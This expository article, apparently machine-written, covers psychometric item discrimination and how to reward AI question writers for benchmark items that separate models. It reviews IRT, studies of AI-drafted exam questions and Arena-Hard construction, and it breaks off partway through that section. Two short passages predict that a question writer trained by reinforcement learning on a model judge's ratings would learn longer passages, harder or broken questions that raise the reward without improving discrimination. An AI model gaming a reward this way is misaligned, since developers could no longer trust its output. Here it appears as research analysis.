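# Rewarding AI Question Writers for Test Items That Separate Models, Not for Items That Attract Attention

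## What item discrimination is and how it differs from popularity

Item discrimination is the degree to which success on a test question rises with the ability, or other trait, that the test measures. A question discriminates well when strong test takers usually get it right and weak ones usually get it wrong. The idea comes from psychometrics, the study of educational and psychological measurement, and examiners have long used it to decide which questions to keep in an exam. It now also matters for benchmarks, the large sets of questions with a common scoring method that developers use to compare language models. Language models have begun to write some of these questions themselves.

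To give feedback to a model that writes questions, developers can have other models answer each question and use a rule to turn the results into a score for its quality. They can use this score to filter out bad questions, or as a reward in reinforcement learning, a training method that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. In reinforcement learning, the choice of rule shapes what the model writes afterwards. If the rule rewards questions that readers like, or questions that nobody can answer, the model learns to write more of them, including questions that nobody can answer because they contain a mistake. Neither kind of question necessarily helps a developer find out which of two models is more capable, or which is better aligned, meaning that it behaves more as its developers and users intend.

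### The basic statistics

An item is a test question together with its scoring rule, since the same wording with a different answer key gives different results. The question writer is the person or model that produces items, and the panel is the set of models or people whose answers are used to judge those items. The panel's results form a response matrix, with a row for each panel member, a column for each item and a score in each cell, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) used results from 102 language models on six benchmarks, and the larger matrices had thousands of columns.

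The simplest summary of a column is the pass rate, the share of the panel that answers the item correctly. School testing often calls this number the "difficulty index", which is confusing because a high value marks an easy item. *Development of a spatial skills test for 4th grade primary school students* follows that convention and classes an item as difficult when its index is below 0.30.

To get the discrimination index, an examiner ranks the panel by total score, takes a group from each end, and subtracts the bottom group's pass rate on the item from the top group's. The result lies between -1 and 1. Group size is a matter of custom. Williams, Kaiser and Long (2026), in *Comparison of Psychometric Performance of Faculty and Student Authored Anatomy Exam Items*, compared the top and bottom 27% of medical students, while *Is a picture worth a thousand words*, a study of histology questions,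 used a third at each end. For a small panel, it is enough to compare the top half with the bottom half.

The point-biserial correlation estimates the same property from every test taker, including those in the middle. It is the correlation between success on one item and the score on the rest of the test:

r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

Here M₁ is the average rest-of-test score of those who passed the item, M₀ is the average for those who failed it, s is the standard deviation of all rest-of-test scores, and p is the pass rate. Many item analyses instead correlate the item with the score on the whole test, which is how *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) defines discrimination. That correlation is slightly inflated because the total includes the item itself, and the inflation is largest in short tests.

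In practice, the index and the correlation mostly agree. *Is a picture worth a thousand words* describes them as highly correlated and treats a value below 0.20 on either as low. Examiners usually review an item with a low value and may drop it. Such reviews are worthwhile for language models because Hofmann and colleagues found that many of the low-discrimination items in their benchmarks had wrong answer labels.

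### Three items with the same pass rate

Suppose eight language models take a test that includes three items, A, B and C. Their scores on the rest of the test run from 8 for the strongest model to 1 for the weakest. The models get the following results on A, B and C.

| Model | Rest of test | Item A | Item B | Item C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
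| 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pass rate | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score variance | | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Discrimination index | | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Point-biserial correlation | | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 |

All four of the top models pass item A and none of the bottom four do, so its index is 1 − 0 = 1. Two models in each half pass item B, so its index is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Only the bottom four pass item C, so its index is 0 − 1 = −1. Item C is a reversed item, one that weaker test takers pass more often than stronger ones. A wrong answer key can produce this pattern, because the strong models give the true answer and are marked wrong, while some of the weak ones happen to give the keyed answer.

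These items have the same pass rate, so pass rates alone can't distinguish them. Score variance can't either, because for a right-or-wrong item it equals p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. A reward for items of medium difficulty, or for items that split the panel evenly, would therefore be the same for all three. Yet a test made of only A and C would give every model a score of 1 out of 2, because the reversed item cancels the good one.

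Harder items do not necessarily discriminate better. An item that only model 1 passes and an item that only model 8 passes both have a pass rate of 0.125, but the first has an index of 0.25 and the second has an index of −0.25. Extreme difficulty also limits the index. When the groups are halves of the panel, the index can be at most twice the pass rate or twice the failure rate, whichever is smaller, so an item that nobody passes has an index of 0. Items that are ambiguous, unanswerable or scored against a wrong answer often look hard only because they are broken.

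### The two-parameter model

The discrimination index depends on both the item and the panel. If eight much stronger models replaced the panel above, they might all pass item A, and its index would fall from 1 to 0 even though the question had not changed. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models designed to deal with this by estimating the test takers' ability and the items' properties together, from the same response matrix. Estimating an item's properties from answers is called item calibration.

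In the two-parameter model, the chance that a test taker passes an item is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. Ability and difficulty lie on one scale, usually centred on 0, with most values between −3 and 3. When θ equals b, the chance of passing is exactly one half. The parameter a sets how steeply the chance climbs around that point, and the slope there is a/4. Baker (2001), in *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, works through an item with b = 1 and a = 0.5. The chance of passing is 0.12 at an ability of −3, 0.50 at 1 and 0.73 at 3, so even a very able test taker fails it about a quarter of the time. Baker also gives a version with a guessing parameter, which lifts the bottom of the curve for multiple-choice items that a test taker can pass by luck.

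Fisher information measures how much an item sharpens the ability estimate of a test taker at a given level. For the two-parameter model it is

I = a²P(1 − P)

Information is the square of the curve's slope divided by the variance of a single pass-or-fail result. The slope, aP(1 − P), is the rate at which the chance of success changes with ability, and the variance, P(1 − P), measures the amount of luck in the result. Dividing gives the formula a²P(1 − P). Information is highest where P = 0.5 and close to zero where success or failure is nearly certain, as *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) explains for a simpler model in which all items share one value of a.

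*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that doubling a quadruples the information. That is exact only where ability equals difficulty. Elsewhere a steeper curve also pushes P towards 0 or 1, and the loss can outweigh the gain. Take two items with b = 0, one steep and one shallow:

| Ability θ | Chance of passing, a = 2 | Information, a = 2 | Chance of passing, a = 0.5 | Information, a = 0.5 |
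|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.04 |

At θ = 0 the steep item gives sixteen times as much information as the shallow one. They give equal information at an ability of about 2.2, and at θ = 3 the shallow item gives almost four times as much as the steep one. If answers to different items are independent given ability, information adds up across a test, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total. Twenty-five steep items therefore give a standard error of 0.2 at θ = 0, and matching that would take 400 shallow items. For a model at θ = 3, the same 25 steep items give a standard error of about 2, which is close to useless on a scale that runs from −3 to 3.

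A steep item is useful only near its own difficulty. Baker describes the limiting case, an item whose curve is a vertical line at an ability of 1.5. It separates everyone above 1.5 from everyone below it but makes no distinction within either group. Hofmann and colleagues simulated a model's steady rise in ability during training on HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning. The most informative items were very easy at the start and very hard at the end. An adaptive test takes advantage of this shift by choosing each item based on the answers so far.

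The formula squares a, so a reversed item with a = −2 has the same information as a good item with a = 2, and a reward based on information would treat them the same. Many fitted models force a to be positive, as Hofmann and colleagues do, but an item like C then gets a nearly flat curve and looks merely uninformative. To catch reversed items, a developer has to check the direction separately, for example with the point-biserial correlation.

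### Steep items and useful items in existing benchmarks

In practice, a steep item can be much less useful than its discrimination suggests. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that the most informative items cluster in a narrow region, where discrimination is high and difficulty is close to the median model's ability. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 41,871 items from 11 widely used benchmarks, using a panel of 12 language models and an IRT model that allows for guessing and for items that even the best models sometimes fail. It ranked the benchmarks by the average properties of their items. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, came third in difficulty, last in discrimination and first in Fisher information. GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, came second in discrimination and last in information. Its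 items are steep, but most of them are too easy for the stronger models on the panel.

Zhou and colleagues then picked small sets of items by different rules and used each set to rank the models. They compared these rankings with a reference ranking that combined two public leaderboards based on human votes. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The results below leave out the weak models.

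| Items | Variance of the models' scores | Agreement with the reference ranking |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 0.0010 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 at random | 0.0009 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 chosen by clustering | 0.0041 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 with the highest discrimination | 0.0000 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 with the highest Fisher information | 0.0030 | 0.90 |

The steepest items separated the weak models from the strong ones but did not separate the strong models from each other. Their variance across the full panel of weak and strong models was 0.18, the largest of any method. They resemble Baker's vertical line, with every strong model on the same side.

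The clustering row measures a different property, separability, which is how far apart different models' scores are on a set of items, regardless of which models score higher. Clustering groups items by which models passed and failed them. It quadrupled the variance of the scores but did not change their agreement with the reference ranking, so greater separability does not necessarily mean a more accurate ranking.

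The agreement of 0.90 needs some caution because the strong group had at most eight models, so one swapped pair changes the figure noticeably, and the items were chosen using the same models they then ranked. The reference ranking is also based on people's votes, which measure how much users liked the models' answers. The failure of the steepest items is more certain, since a variance of zero does not depend on the reference ranking.

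### Popularity

Popularity is any signal that people choose, use, praise or talk about an item, commonly ratings, votes, use counts, expert approval, adoption and press attention. None of these requires a response matrix, so each can rise while discrimination stays the same.

Ratings reflect what readers notice in a question, such as clear wording or an interesting subject. A question that the whole panel passes can get top marks from every reader and still have a discrimination index of 0. Votes have the same weakness and also favor whatever stands out in a comparison, so a funny or surprising question can beat a dull one that separates the panel cleanly. Use counts rise when a question is short, sits near the top of a list, or covers a topic on an upcoming exam. Heavy use produces more answers, which make the estimate of discrimination more precise but do not raise discrimination itself.

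Expert reviewers can catch factual errors and wrong answer keys, but their approval does not ensure high discrimination. In the anatomy exams that Williams and colleagues analysed, faculty had reviewed and approved every item, whether a lecturer or a senior student had written it. The average discrimination index on the eight exams was still only between 0.17 and 0.22, around the usual threshold for "low", partly because the items were easy, with average pass rates between 0.80 and 0.88. When 88% of students pass an item, the index cannot exceed 0.44 even if everyone who fails belongs to the bottom 27%. The reviewers may well have approved questions on facts that every future doctor should know, which are suitable for a medical exam but separate students poorly.

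Language models have done worse than experts at judging discrimination. In *Foundational ASSIST*, Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models pairs of school mathematics problems and asked which problem better separates able students from weaker ones. The correct answers came from an IRT model fitted to 1.7 million student responses. The models chose correctly between 31% and 47% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. When asked which problem was harder, they were right 64% to 69% of the time. Replies that the researchers could not parse counted as wrong, which may explain a little of the shortfall but does not easily explain why accuracy was lower when the true gap in discrimination was wider. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, for example, went from 38% on small gaps to 24% on larger ones. Worden and colleagues suspect that the models took the harder problem to be the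 more discriminating one. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no examples or special training, and newer ones may do better. Still, the result is a reason not to reward a question writer based on another model's opinion of its questions.

Adoption is popularity among the people who run evaluations. They tend to choose a benchmark because it is free, easy to run and already used in the papers a new result has to compete with. All 11 benchmarks in the study by Zhou and colleagues were widely adopted, yet together they barely separated the strong models. Wide adoption can even lower discrimination over time, because questions and answers from a well-known benchmark circulate online and may end up in training data. A weak model can then pass items from memory. Zhou and colleagues treat unusually high guessing rates on some items as a sign of this risk, although multiple-choice formats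 also raise guessing rates.

The press tends to cover questions that no model can answer. Until one can, their pass rate and discrimination index are both zero. They may become good items later, once some models on the panel can solve them and others cannot, but the earlier publicity doesn't affect whether that happens.

### Discrimination and validity

An item must discriminate to help rank models. If strong and weak models pass it equally often, it adds only noise to the ranking. But discrimination does not establish validity, which is whether an item measures the trait it is meant to measure. Baker notes that difficulty and discrimination describe the shape of an item's curve, and that whether the item measures the intended ability is a separate question. The distinction matters because the point-biserial correlation compares an item with the rest of the test, and IRT estimates ability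 from the same set of answers. If most of a test measures the wrong thing, the items that measure it best will get the highest discrimination values, and a valid item among them may look like a bad one.

In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked at Web of Lies, a task of 250 yes-or-no reasoning questions. One model, BgGPT, got all 122 questions right whose correct answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose correct answer was "No". Another, Hebrew-Gemma, did the reverse. A test made only of the "Yes" questions would give BgGPT 100% and Hebrew-Gemma zero, and a test made only of the "No" questions would swap those scores. Either test would separate the two models perfectly, and all its items would rank them the same way. The most likely explanation is that each model has a habit of giving one answer, though the records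 show only which answers were correct, not what the models wrote. A third model got 229 of the 250 right, so the full set does measure something beyond this habit.

Such habits can also distort results on a large, varied test. Luo and colleagues analysed 1,348 models on the 5,761 items of BIG-Bench Hard, which includes Web of Lies. They estimated how much of each model's score was associated with particular correct answers, such as "Yes" or the option label "A". When they removed that part, two models whose totals differed by only 14 items moved in opposite directions. One fell from 396th place to 814th, and the other rose from 344th to 97th. The adjusted ranking is not necessarily the true one. In a separate check on 18 models, a similar adjustment moved the ranking further from the one obtained by scoring the text of the options instead of their labels.

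Evidence of validity has to come from outside the items. Hofmann and colleagues looked for it by testing how well a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that targets the same ability. For instance, they used results on HellaSwag to predict ranks on WinoGrande, which also tests common sense. A good prediction is some reassurance, but two multiple-choice benchmarks can share a weakness, and an answer habit that raises a model's score on one may also raise it on the other.

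## Exam questions written by students and by AI: approval compared with answers

Schools and universities often have evidence of both what people think of an exam question and how test takers answer it. Comparing the two shows whether approval can replace measuring how well the question separates stronger test takers from weaker ones.

Students use PeerWise, a free online platform from the University of Auckland, to write multiple-choice questions for their classmates and to answer, rate and discuss each other's questions. Under the platform's guidelines, which Edinburgh Napier University reproduces on its website, raters should judge whether a question is good enough for a final exam and whether its explanation would help someone who got it wrong. They should not rate easy and hard questions differently. A rating therefore reflects the explanation as well as the question.

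### Choosing student questions by trial or by judgement

*Selecting student-authored questions for summative assessments* (Huang, Hancock and colleagues, 2021) describes an exam that included questions written by students and counted for 10% of the final mark. More than 600 second-year biochemistry students at the University of Sydney practised criticising existing questions, then wrote their own and revised them after comments from classmates.

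The researchers tried out 702 questions in a low-stakes test on PeerWise. Each student answered at least 40 questions from a pool of about 110. For each question, the researchers calculated the pass rate and the discrimination index, using the top and bottom thirds of the class. They kept all the past exam questions automatically and selected from the rest by looking for an index above 0.2 and a pass rate of around 0.6, which left about 200 questions in total. They then checked for ambiguity and for wrong options that nobody chose, and an academic confirmed that each question had one correct answer and fitted the syllabus.

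The trial gave only a rough estimate of each question's discrimination index. Most questions had about 25 to 35 answers, so the top and bottom thirds held around ten students each, and the standard error of the index was about 0.2, as large as the threshold. Some questions must have been selected or rejected by chance, although a filter like this still improves a pool on average. When Huang and colleagues compared the trial with the real exam, the index values broadly agreed between 0.2 and 0.6 and differed more at the extremes.

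Besides these student questions, the exam included student questions from the previous year that academics had picked and revised, questions that students had collected from textbooks and websites, and questions from past exams. The researchers sorted 126 exam questions into classes using their discrimination, IRT curves and the options that students chose. "Standard" questions separated passing students from failing ones, and "hard" questions separated students near the top. "Barrier" questions were deliberately easy checks of basic knowledge.

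| Source | Questions | Standard | Hard | Barrier | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student questions, chosen by trial | 46 | 27 | 14 | 3 | 2 |
| Student questions, chosen and edited by academics | 30 | 19 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Textbook and web questions | 30 | 19 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Past exam questions | 20 | 11 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

Trial data worked about as well as academic judgement and took much less staff time. The difference between two poor questions out of 46 and none out of 30 could easily be chance. However, the researchers also dropped the academics' picks that did badly in the trial, so the academics' route did not test approval alone. The exam also did not include a random sample of student questions, so the results do not show how much either method improved on no selection.

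The academics noticed that when they selected questions by hand, they were biased towards ones that showed creativity, insight and effort. Such questions can discriminate well, but they are often complex and need more editing to remove ambiguities and make every wrong option plausible.

The textbook questions give some indirect evidence about whether well-liked questions discriminate. Students submitted 667 of them and rated each from 0, for surface recall, to 6, for creative thinking. To go forward, a question needed a rating of at least 2, at least ten answers and a single most popular option. An expert then checked it. The 30 that reached the exam did no better than questions from the other sources, and only four were hard. The evidence is indirect because the scale measured the depth of thinking a question required, not its overall quality, and because Huang and colleagues did not correlate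 ratings with discrimination question by question.

They also warn against relying on the index alone. A poor question can have a high index if none of its options is quite right and stronger students are better at finding the least wrong one. A potentially excellent question can have a low or negative index if strong students fall for a subtle wrong option that average students never consider. They therefore recommend using the index as a first filter, followed by an academic's check. A reward based only on discrimination would likewise favour the first kind of question and penalise the second.

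### Heavy use in a medical question bank

Walsh (2017), in *Formative student-authored question bank*, studied students at Cardiff University's medical school who could use PeerWise as they liked. Over two academic years, two cohorts wrote 4,671 questions and answered questions 606,658 times. For each of three year groups, the analysis covered the 100 most-answered questions and counted only students' first attempts. The average point-biserial correlation was 0.485, 0.446 and 0.480 in the three groups. Only two of the 300 questions fell below 0.2, the minimum the medical school requires to reuse a question in an exam.

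In focus groups, the students worried about the quality of the questions and said they could not always trust the answers, even though the questions had high measured discrimination. They wanted staff to review the questions, but staff had reviewed fewer than 5% of them.

The heavily used questions in this bank were clearly not poor, but they may not have been better than the less popular ones, which Walsh did not analyse. The correlations between item and total scores may also be somewhat too high. Average pass rates were between 0.36 and 0.44, which is low for revision questions about a course the students were taking, possibly because the software counted skipped questions as wrong. If so, students who answered more questions would tend to score higher on each item and on the total, and the correlations would partly measure activity instead of knowledge.

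### Approval of AI-written questions

Most research on AI-written exam questions has relied on expert opinion alone. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 60 papers, most of which did not evaluate the questions psychometrically. Studies that collected both opinions and answers suggest that this is a serious gap.

In *Looks good on paper*, 109 university lecturers judged multiple-choice questions written by PREPARE, a language-model workflow. They rated the AI questions about as highly as human-written ones and chose AI questions for 45% of a mock exam. When 336 first-year students took tests containing both kinds, the AI questions were psychometrically weaker overall.

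Sze (2026), in *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine*, found a similar mismatch after careful human editing. For each of 30 topics from a national exam for family doctors in Singapore, educators wrote one question themselves and edited another that ChatGPT-5.1 had drafted. They corrected clinical errors, adapted the drafts to local guidelines and improved the wording. Seventy-three doctors preparing for the exam answered all 60 questions without knowing which ones ChatGPT had drafted.

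| Measure | AI-drafted questions | Educators' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Average point-biserial correlation | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Questions with a correlation of at least 0.30 | 2 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Reversed items | 6 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Reliability of the 30 questions | 0.38 | 0.60 |

Reliability is how consistently a set of questions ranks the same people. Using a standard formula that relates reliability to test length, Sze estimated that an exam would need 116 questions like the AI-drafted ones to reach a reliability of 0.70, but only 48 like the educators' own. Weak discrimination therefore means that test takers have to answer more than twice as many questions for the same reliability.

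The doctors rated the two kinds of question about equally clear, relevant and difficult, even though one set separated test takers less well. Their difficulty ratings were still informative, because the questions they rated as harder tended to have lower pass rates, with correlations of -0.72 for the AI-drafted questions and -0.54 for the others.

The difference in discrimination did not reach statistical significance, because its p-value was 0.04 and the study required 0.025 to account for making two comparisons. With 73 test takers, the standard error of a single correlation is about 0.12, so some of the nine reversed items may be reversed only by chance. The wrong options do suggest a cause, though. Five of the six reversed AI items had at least three wrong options that fewer than 5% of the doctors chose, and four had at least one wrong option that stronger doctors tended to prefer. An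 editor who checks only that the keyed answer is right and the wording is clear can easily miss both problems.

Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, held AI items to a higher standard by comparing them with fourth-grade questions from TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. In a first round, ten experienced teachers, five of mathematics and five of science, reviewed questions from TIMSS and from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They rated the TIMSS questions somewhat better overall, but the gap was often small. For instance, when GPT-4o had seen three examples, 63% of the ratings of its mathematics questions were "ready to use", compared with 66% for TIMSS.

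The teachers also disagreed with each other, more about whether a question was useful or attractive than about whether it was correct. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, their agreement on correctness was 0.85 in mathematics and 0.75 in science. Agreement on usefulness in a test was 0.38 and 0.20, and on attractiveness 0.24 and 0.15. One teacher's opinion of a question's usefulness is therefore a weak guide to another teacher's opinion, let alone to how pupils will answer. The teachers were not trained together, which may have lowered their agreement.

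In a second round, 1,201 Polish pupils answered a mix of TIMSS and AI questions. Four of the 96 AI questions were reversed, and another 11 had a discrimination parameter below 0.5. None of the 95 TIMSS questions was reversed, and six fell below 0.5. A third of the AI questions were far too easy or far too hard for the pupils, compared with five of the TIMSS questions. Asking GPT-4o for harder questions did not reliably produce them.

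Apart from these faults, the AI items seemed to measure much the same thing as the TIMSS items. When Muszyński and colleagues estimated separate abilities from the two kinds of item, the two abilities correlated at 0.88 in mathematics and 0.90 in science. A minority of bad items accounts for much of the difference in quality.

Teachers' approval did not screen out the reversed items. Three of the four were among the 32 AI items that teachers had selected, about a third of the total. These numbers are too small to show that the teachers made things worse, since chance alone would put at least three of the four in that set about one time in nine. The teachers did choose science questions of more suitable difficulty than those in the unselected AI sets, and, as in Singapore, people judged difficulty better than discrimination.

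### Why a large field study found parity

Isley and colleagues got a more favorable result with 1,686 students in 91 American college classes. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote multiple-choice questions from each course's syllabus, homework and past exams. The same model then checked whether each question suited the course and differed from earlier ones. Accepted and rejected questions went back into the question-writing prompt as good and bad examples. Once 20 questions had passed, the model checked them again, removed any whose answer it flagged as wrong and kept the ten it rated hardest.

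Students in 71 classes took these AI exams. Students in the other 20, all statistics classes, took questions from a 2012 practice exam for AP Statistics, a college-level course for American high school students. The average discrimination parameter was 1.3 for the AI questions and 1.2 for the AP questions. The estimated difference was 0.09, with a 95% interval from -0.09 to 0.25, so the data are consistent with a small advantage for either set of questions.

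| Study | AI writer | Editing and selection | Comparison items | Test takers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muszyński and colleagues | GPT-4o | No real editing; teachers chose a third | TIMSS questions | 1,201 pupils | 4 of 96 AI items reversed, 0 of 95 TIMSS items |
| Isley and colleagues | o3-mini | Model discarded weak items and kept the hardest | AP Statistics questions | 1,686 students | Average discrimination 1.3 for AI, 1.2 for AP |
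| Sze | ChatGPT-5.1 | Educators edited every item | New questions by educators | 73 doctors | Average point-biserial 0.09 for AI, 0.18 for educators |

Human editing does not explain the pattern. In Singapore, the AI questions given to doctors did worse than the educators' own even though experts had edited them. The American students answered AI questions that no person had edited. Selection may explain more, because o3-mini threw out questions with disputed answers, while the Singapore study had one AI-drafted question per topic. But no class took unfiltered AI questions, so the field study cannot show how much the filter helped.

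The comparison items probably mattered too. TIMSS questions are written, tested and revised over a long period, so they are hard to match. The AP questions were also professional work, but they weren't written for these classes. o3-mini matched them to each course and put the harder ones first, and students answered only 39% of them correctly, compared with 60% of the AI questions. On very hard multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses make up more of the correct answers, which tends to lower discrimination. The study therefore compared AI questions tailored to a course with human questions borrowed from elsewhere. In Singapore, by contrast, educators and ChatGPT worked from the same topics and instructions.

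The field study is also less informative about individual AI questions than its size suggests. The 1,208 students who took AI exams were spread over 71 classes, about 17 per class, and each course had its own questions. A typical AI question therefore had a few dozen answers at most, while the 24 AP questions had about 200 each. Isley and colleagues used a model that pulls poorly measured items towards the average, which is a sensible way to handle scarce data but hides unusual items. This may be why no AI questions fell in the "low" discrimination category while two AP questions did.

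The model also assumed that every question had positive discrimination. It would have given a reversed item a low positive value, and the pull towards the average would then have raised that value further. So the study could not detect reversed items, the fault found among AI items in both Poland and Singapore. A minority of items could have been reversed even though the study found parity on average.

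The Polish pupils and the Singaporean doctors answered both kinds of question, while each American student answered only one kind. The researchers did not assign the American classes to exams at random. They linked the two groups through a shared test of quantitative reasoning at the start of the semester and assumed that each student's ability stayed constant until the end. If one group learned more than the other during the semester, the comparison would be inaccurate.

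Smaller studies have also disagreed. Isley and colleagues mention one with 36 students in which ChatGPT's questions discriminated slightly less well than human-written ones, and one with 207 people in which language-model questions discriminated slightly better. The evidence suggests that AI can write many questions that separate people about as well as human-written ones, but that it also produces more reversed items, which reviewers often fail to notice. Newer models than the ones in these studies may make fewer such mistakes, but a developer would need test takers' answers to find out.

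### Predicting discrimination from the text

Using a language model to estimate a question's discrimination without a trial would save a great deal of time. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 models on this task with 793 multiple-choice reading questions from Cambridge. Each question had a point-biserial correlation, a measure of discrimination, calculated from real test takers' results. The models predicted that correlation from the passage, the question, the options and the correct answer.

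The researchers gave each model one neutral prompt and three that asked it to act as a test taker with low, medium or high proficiency, which made 168 combinations of model and prompt. They measured success with a rank correlation between predicted and true discrimination.

The questions came from four levels of English, from B1 (intermediate) to C2 (the most advanced), and average discrimination fell from 0.41 at B1 to 0.24 at C2. A model could therefore get a positive overall correlation just by recognising a question's level, even if it couldn't tell a good question from a bad one at the same level. To remove this advantage, the researchers also calculated the correlation within each level.

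| Method | Overall correlation | Correlation within levels |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction, median of 168 | -0.035 | 0.012 |
| Direct prediction, best of 168 | 0.152 | 0.172 |
| Average discrimination of the question's level | 0.266 | none |
| Simulated answers, all 168 | 0.255 | 0.231 |
| Estimate from human difficulty data | 0.370 | 0.246 |

The best direct prediction came from GPT-5.5 with the low-proficiency prompt. Its overall correlation was 0.152, lower than the 0.266 from giving every question the average for its level. Even 0.152 is probably a little too high, since Chen and colleagues picked this combination as the best of 168 after seeing the results. Only 13 of the 168 combinations had a within-level correlation clearly above zero.

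Adding examples to the prompt did not help GPT-5.5 rank questions within a level. With four questions and their true values in the prompt, its overall correlation rose from 0.129 to 0.263, but its within-level correlation fell from 0.103 to 0.038. The examples had taught it the usual range of values and the differences between levels. Smaller text models that Chen and colleagues trained on the human data also did no better than chance within levels. The text may still contain useful clues, but they are hard to extract with the researchers' methods and data.

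Some models seemed to rely on misleading cues. Nineteen had a negative overall correlation, and on average they predicted higher discrimination for questions with longer passages and for harder questions. In this collection, harder questions discriminated less, with a correlation of -0.374 between difficulty and discrimination. Worden and colleagues suspected the same confusion in the models they tested.

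The second method used answers instead of opinions. The models answered the questions without seeing the key, and Chen and colleagues treated each of the 168 sets of answers as a test taker. For each question, they correlated success on it with the score on the other questions at the same level. The results correlated with human discrimination at 0.255 overall and 0.231 within levels. An earlier version of the calculation, which used scores from all levels together, gave 0.243 overall.

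Simulated discrimination predicts true discrimination too weakly to replace a trial with people, but it can help reviewers decide which questions to check first. If they checked the fifth of the questions with the lowest simulated discrimination, they would find about 41% of all the questions whose true discrimination was 0.2 or less. About one in four of the questions they checked would have discrimination that low, twice the rate in the whole collection.

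Nearly all of the useful signal came from differences between models. With only the neutral prompt, the 42 models gave a within-level correlation of 0.210, while the four prompts on a single model gave an average of -0.006. The models were poor at playing weaker and stronger test takers. Only eight of the 42 got steadily more answers right as the prompt moved from low to high proficiency, and the average gap between the lowest and highest levels was about half a percentage point. The prompts were short and did not describe typical mistakes, so more detailed ones might work better.

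How often the models picked a wrong option correlated at 0.315 with how often people picked it. A question's discrimination depends on whether its wrong options attract weaker test takers more than stronger ones, and on that measure the correlation between models and people was only 0.086. The models' choices therefore gave some indication of which wrong answers tempted people, but little indication of which test takers they tempted.

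### Model opinions as a reward

These results strengthen the case against using a model's ratings of discrimination as the reward. With a rank correlation of 0.15, the ratings account for only about 2% of the variation in the true ranking, so reinforcement learning would favor whatever else raises them. With judges like the 19 models above, the writer would probably learn to write longer passages and harder questions. The correlation could fall further during training as the writer found more features that raise the rating without improving discrimination. This is a prediction, since Chen and colleagues studied only reading questions and did not train a question writer.

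A model's opinion may be more useful for finding broken items, as when o3-mini checked for disputed answers in the American study, but it still needs a safeguard. GPT-4o wrote a question for Muszyński and colleagues that asked for the largest number that can be added to 84 to give a result divisible by 4. No largest number exists, because any multiple of 4 works. When the researchers gave the question back to GPT-4o, it answered "4" and judged the problem suitable for pupils in roughly the fifth or sixth grade. A second model with different weaknesses, or a formal check where one is possible, would be a better safeguard than asking the model that wrote the question to check it.

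Rewards based on answers are more promising, provided that the panel contains models that differ in ability, rather than one model playing several roles. The weak correlation between simulated and human discrimination matters less when the purpose is to compare models, because the panel's answers are then direct evidence of which questions separate its members, rather than a rough substitute for people's answers.

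## Crowd-sourced questions: Chatbot Arena prompts and Humanity's Last Exam

Chatbot Arena and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) both collected questions from the public and attracted wide attention. On the Chatbot Arena website, people type any prompt that interests them, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. HLE contributors competed for prizes and had to submit questions that the leading models of the time answered incorrectly. Neither method directly selects questions for how well they separate models.

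### From Chatbot Arena prompts to Arena-Hard

Many Chatbot Arena prompts are greetings, simple factual questions or requests too vague to have a good answer. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a pipeline called BenchBuilder to find the useful prompts. They used it to make Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 prompts.

They started with 200,000 prompts and removed duplicates, conversations of more than one turn and anything not in English. They then converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used a clustering algorithm to group similar prompts into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it had: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application.

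The researchers discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics with an average below five. More than 500 topics remained. The researchers chose 250 of them at random and took two prompts from each. When GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled 75,000 Chatbot Arena prompts in the same way, only 18% got six points or more. Labelling all 200,000 prompts cost about $500, while the expert-written questions for GPQA, a benchmark of about the same size, cost over $120,000.

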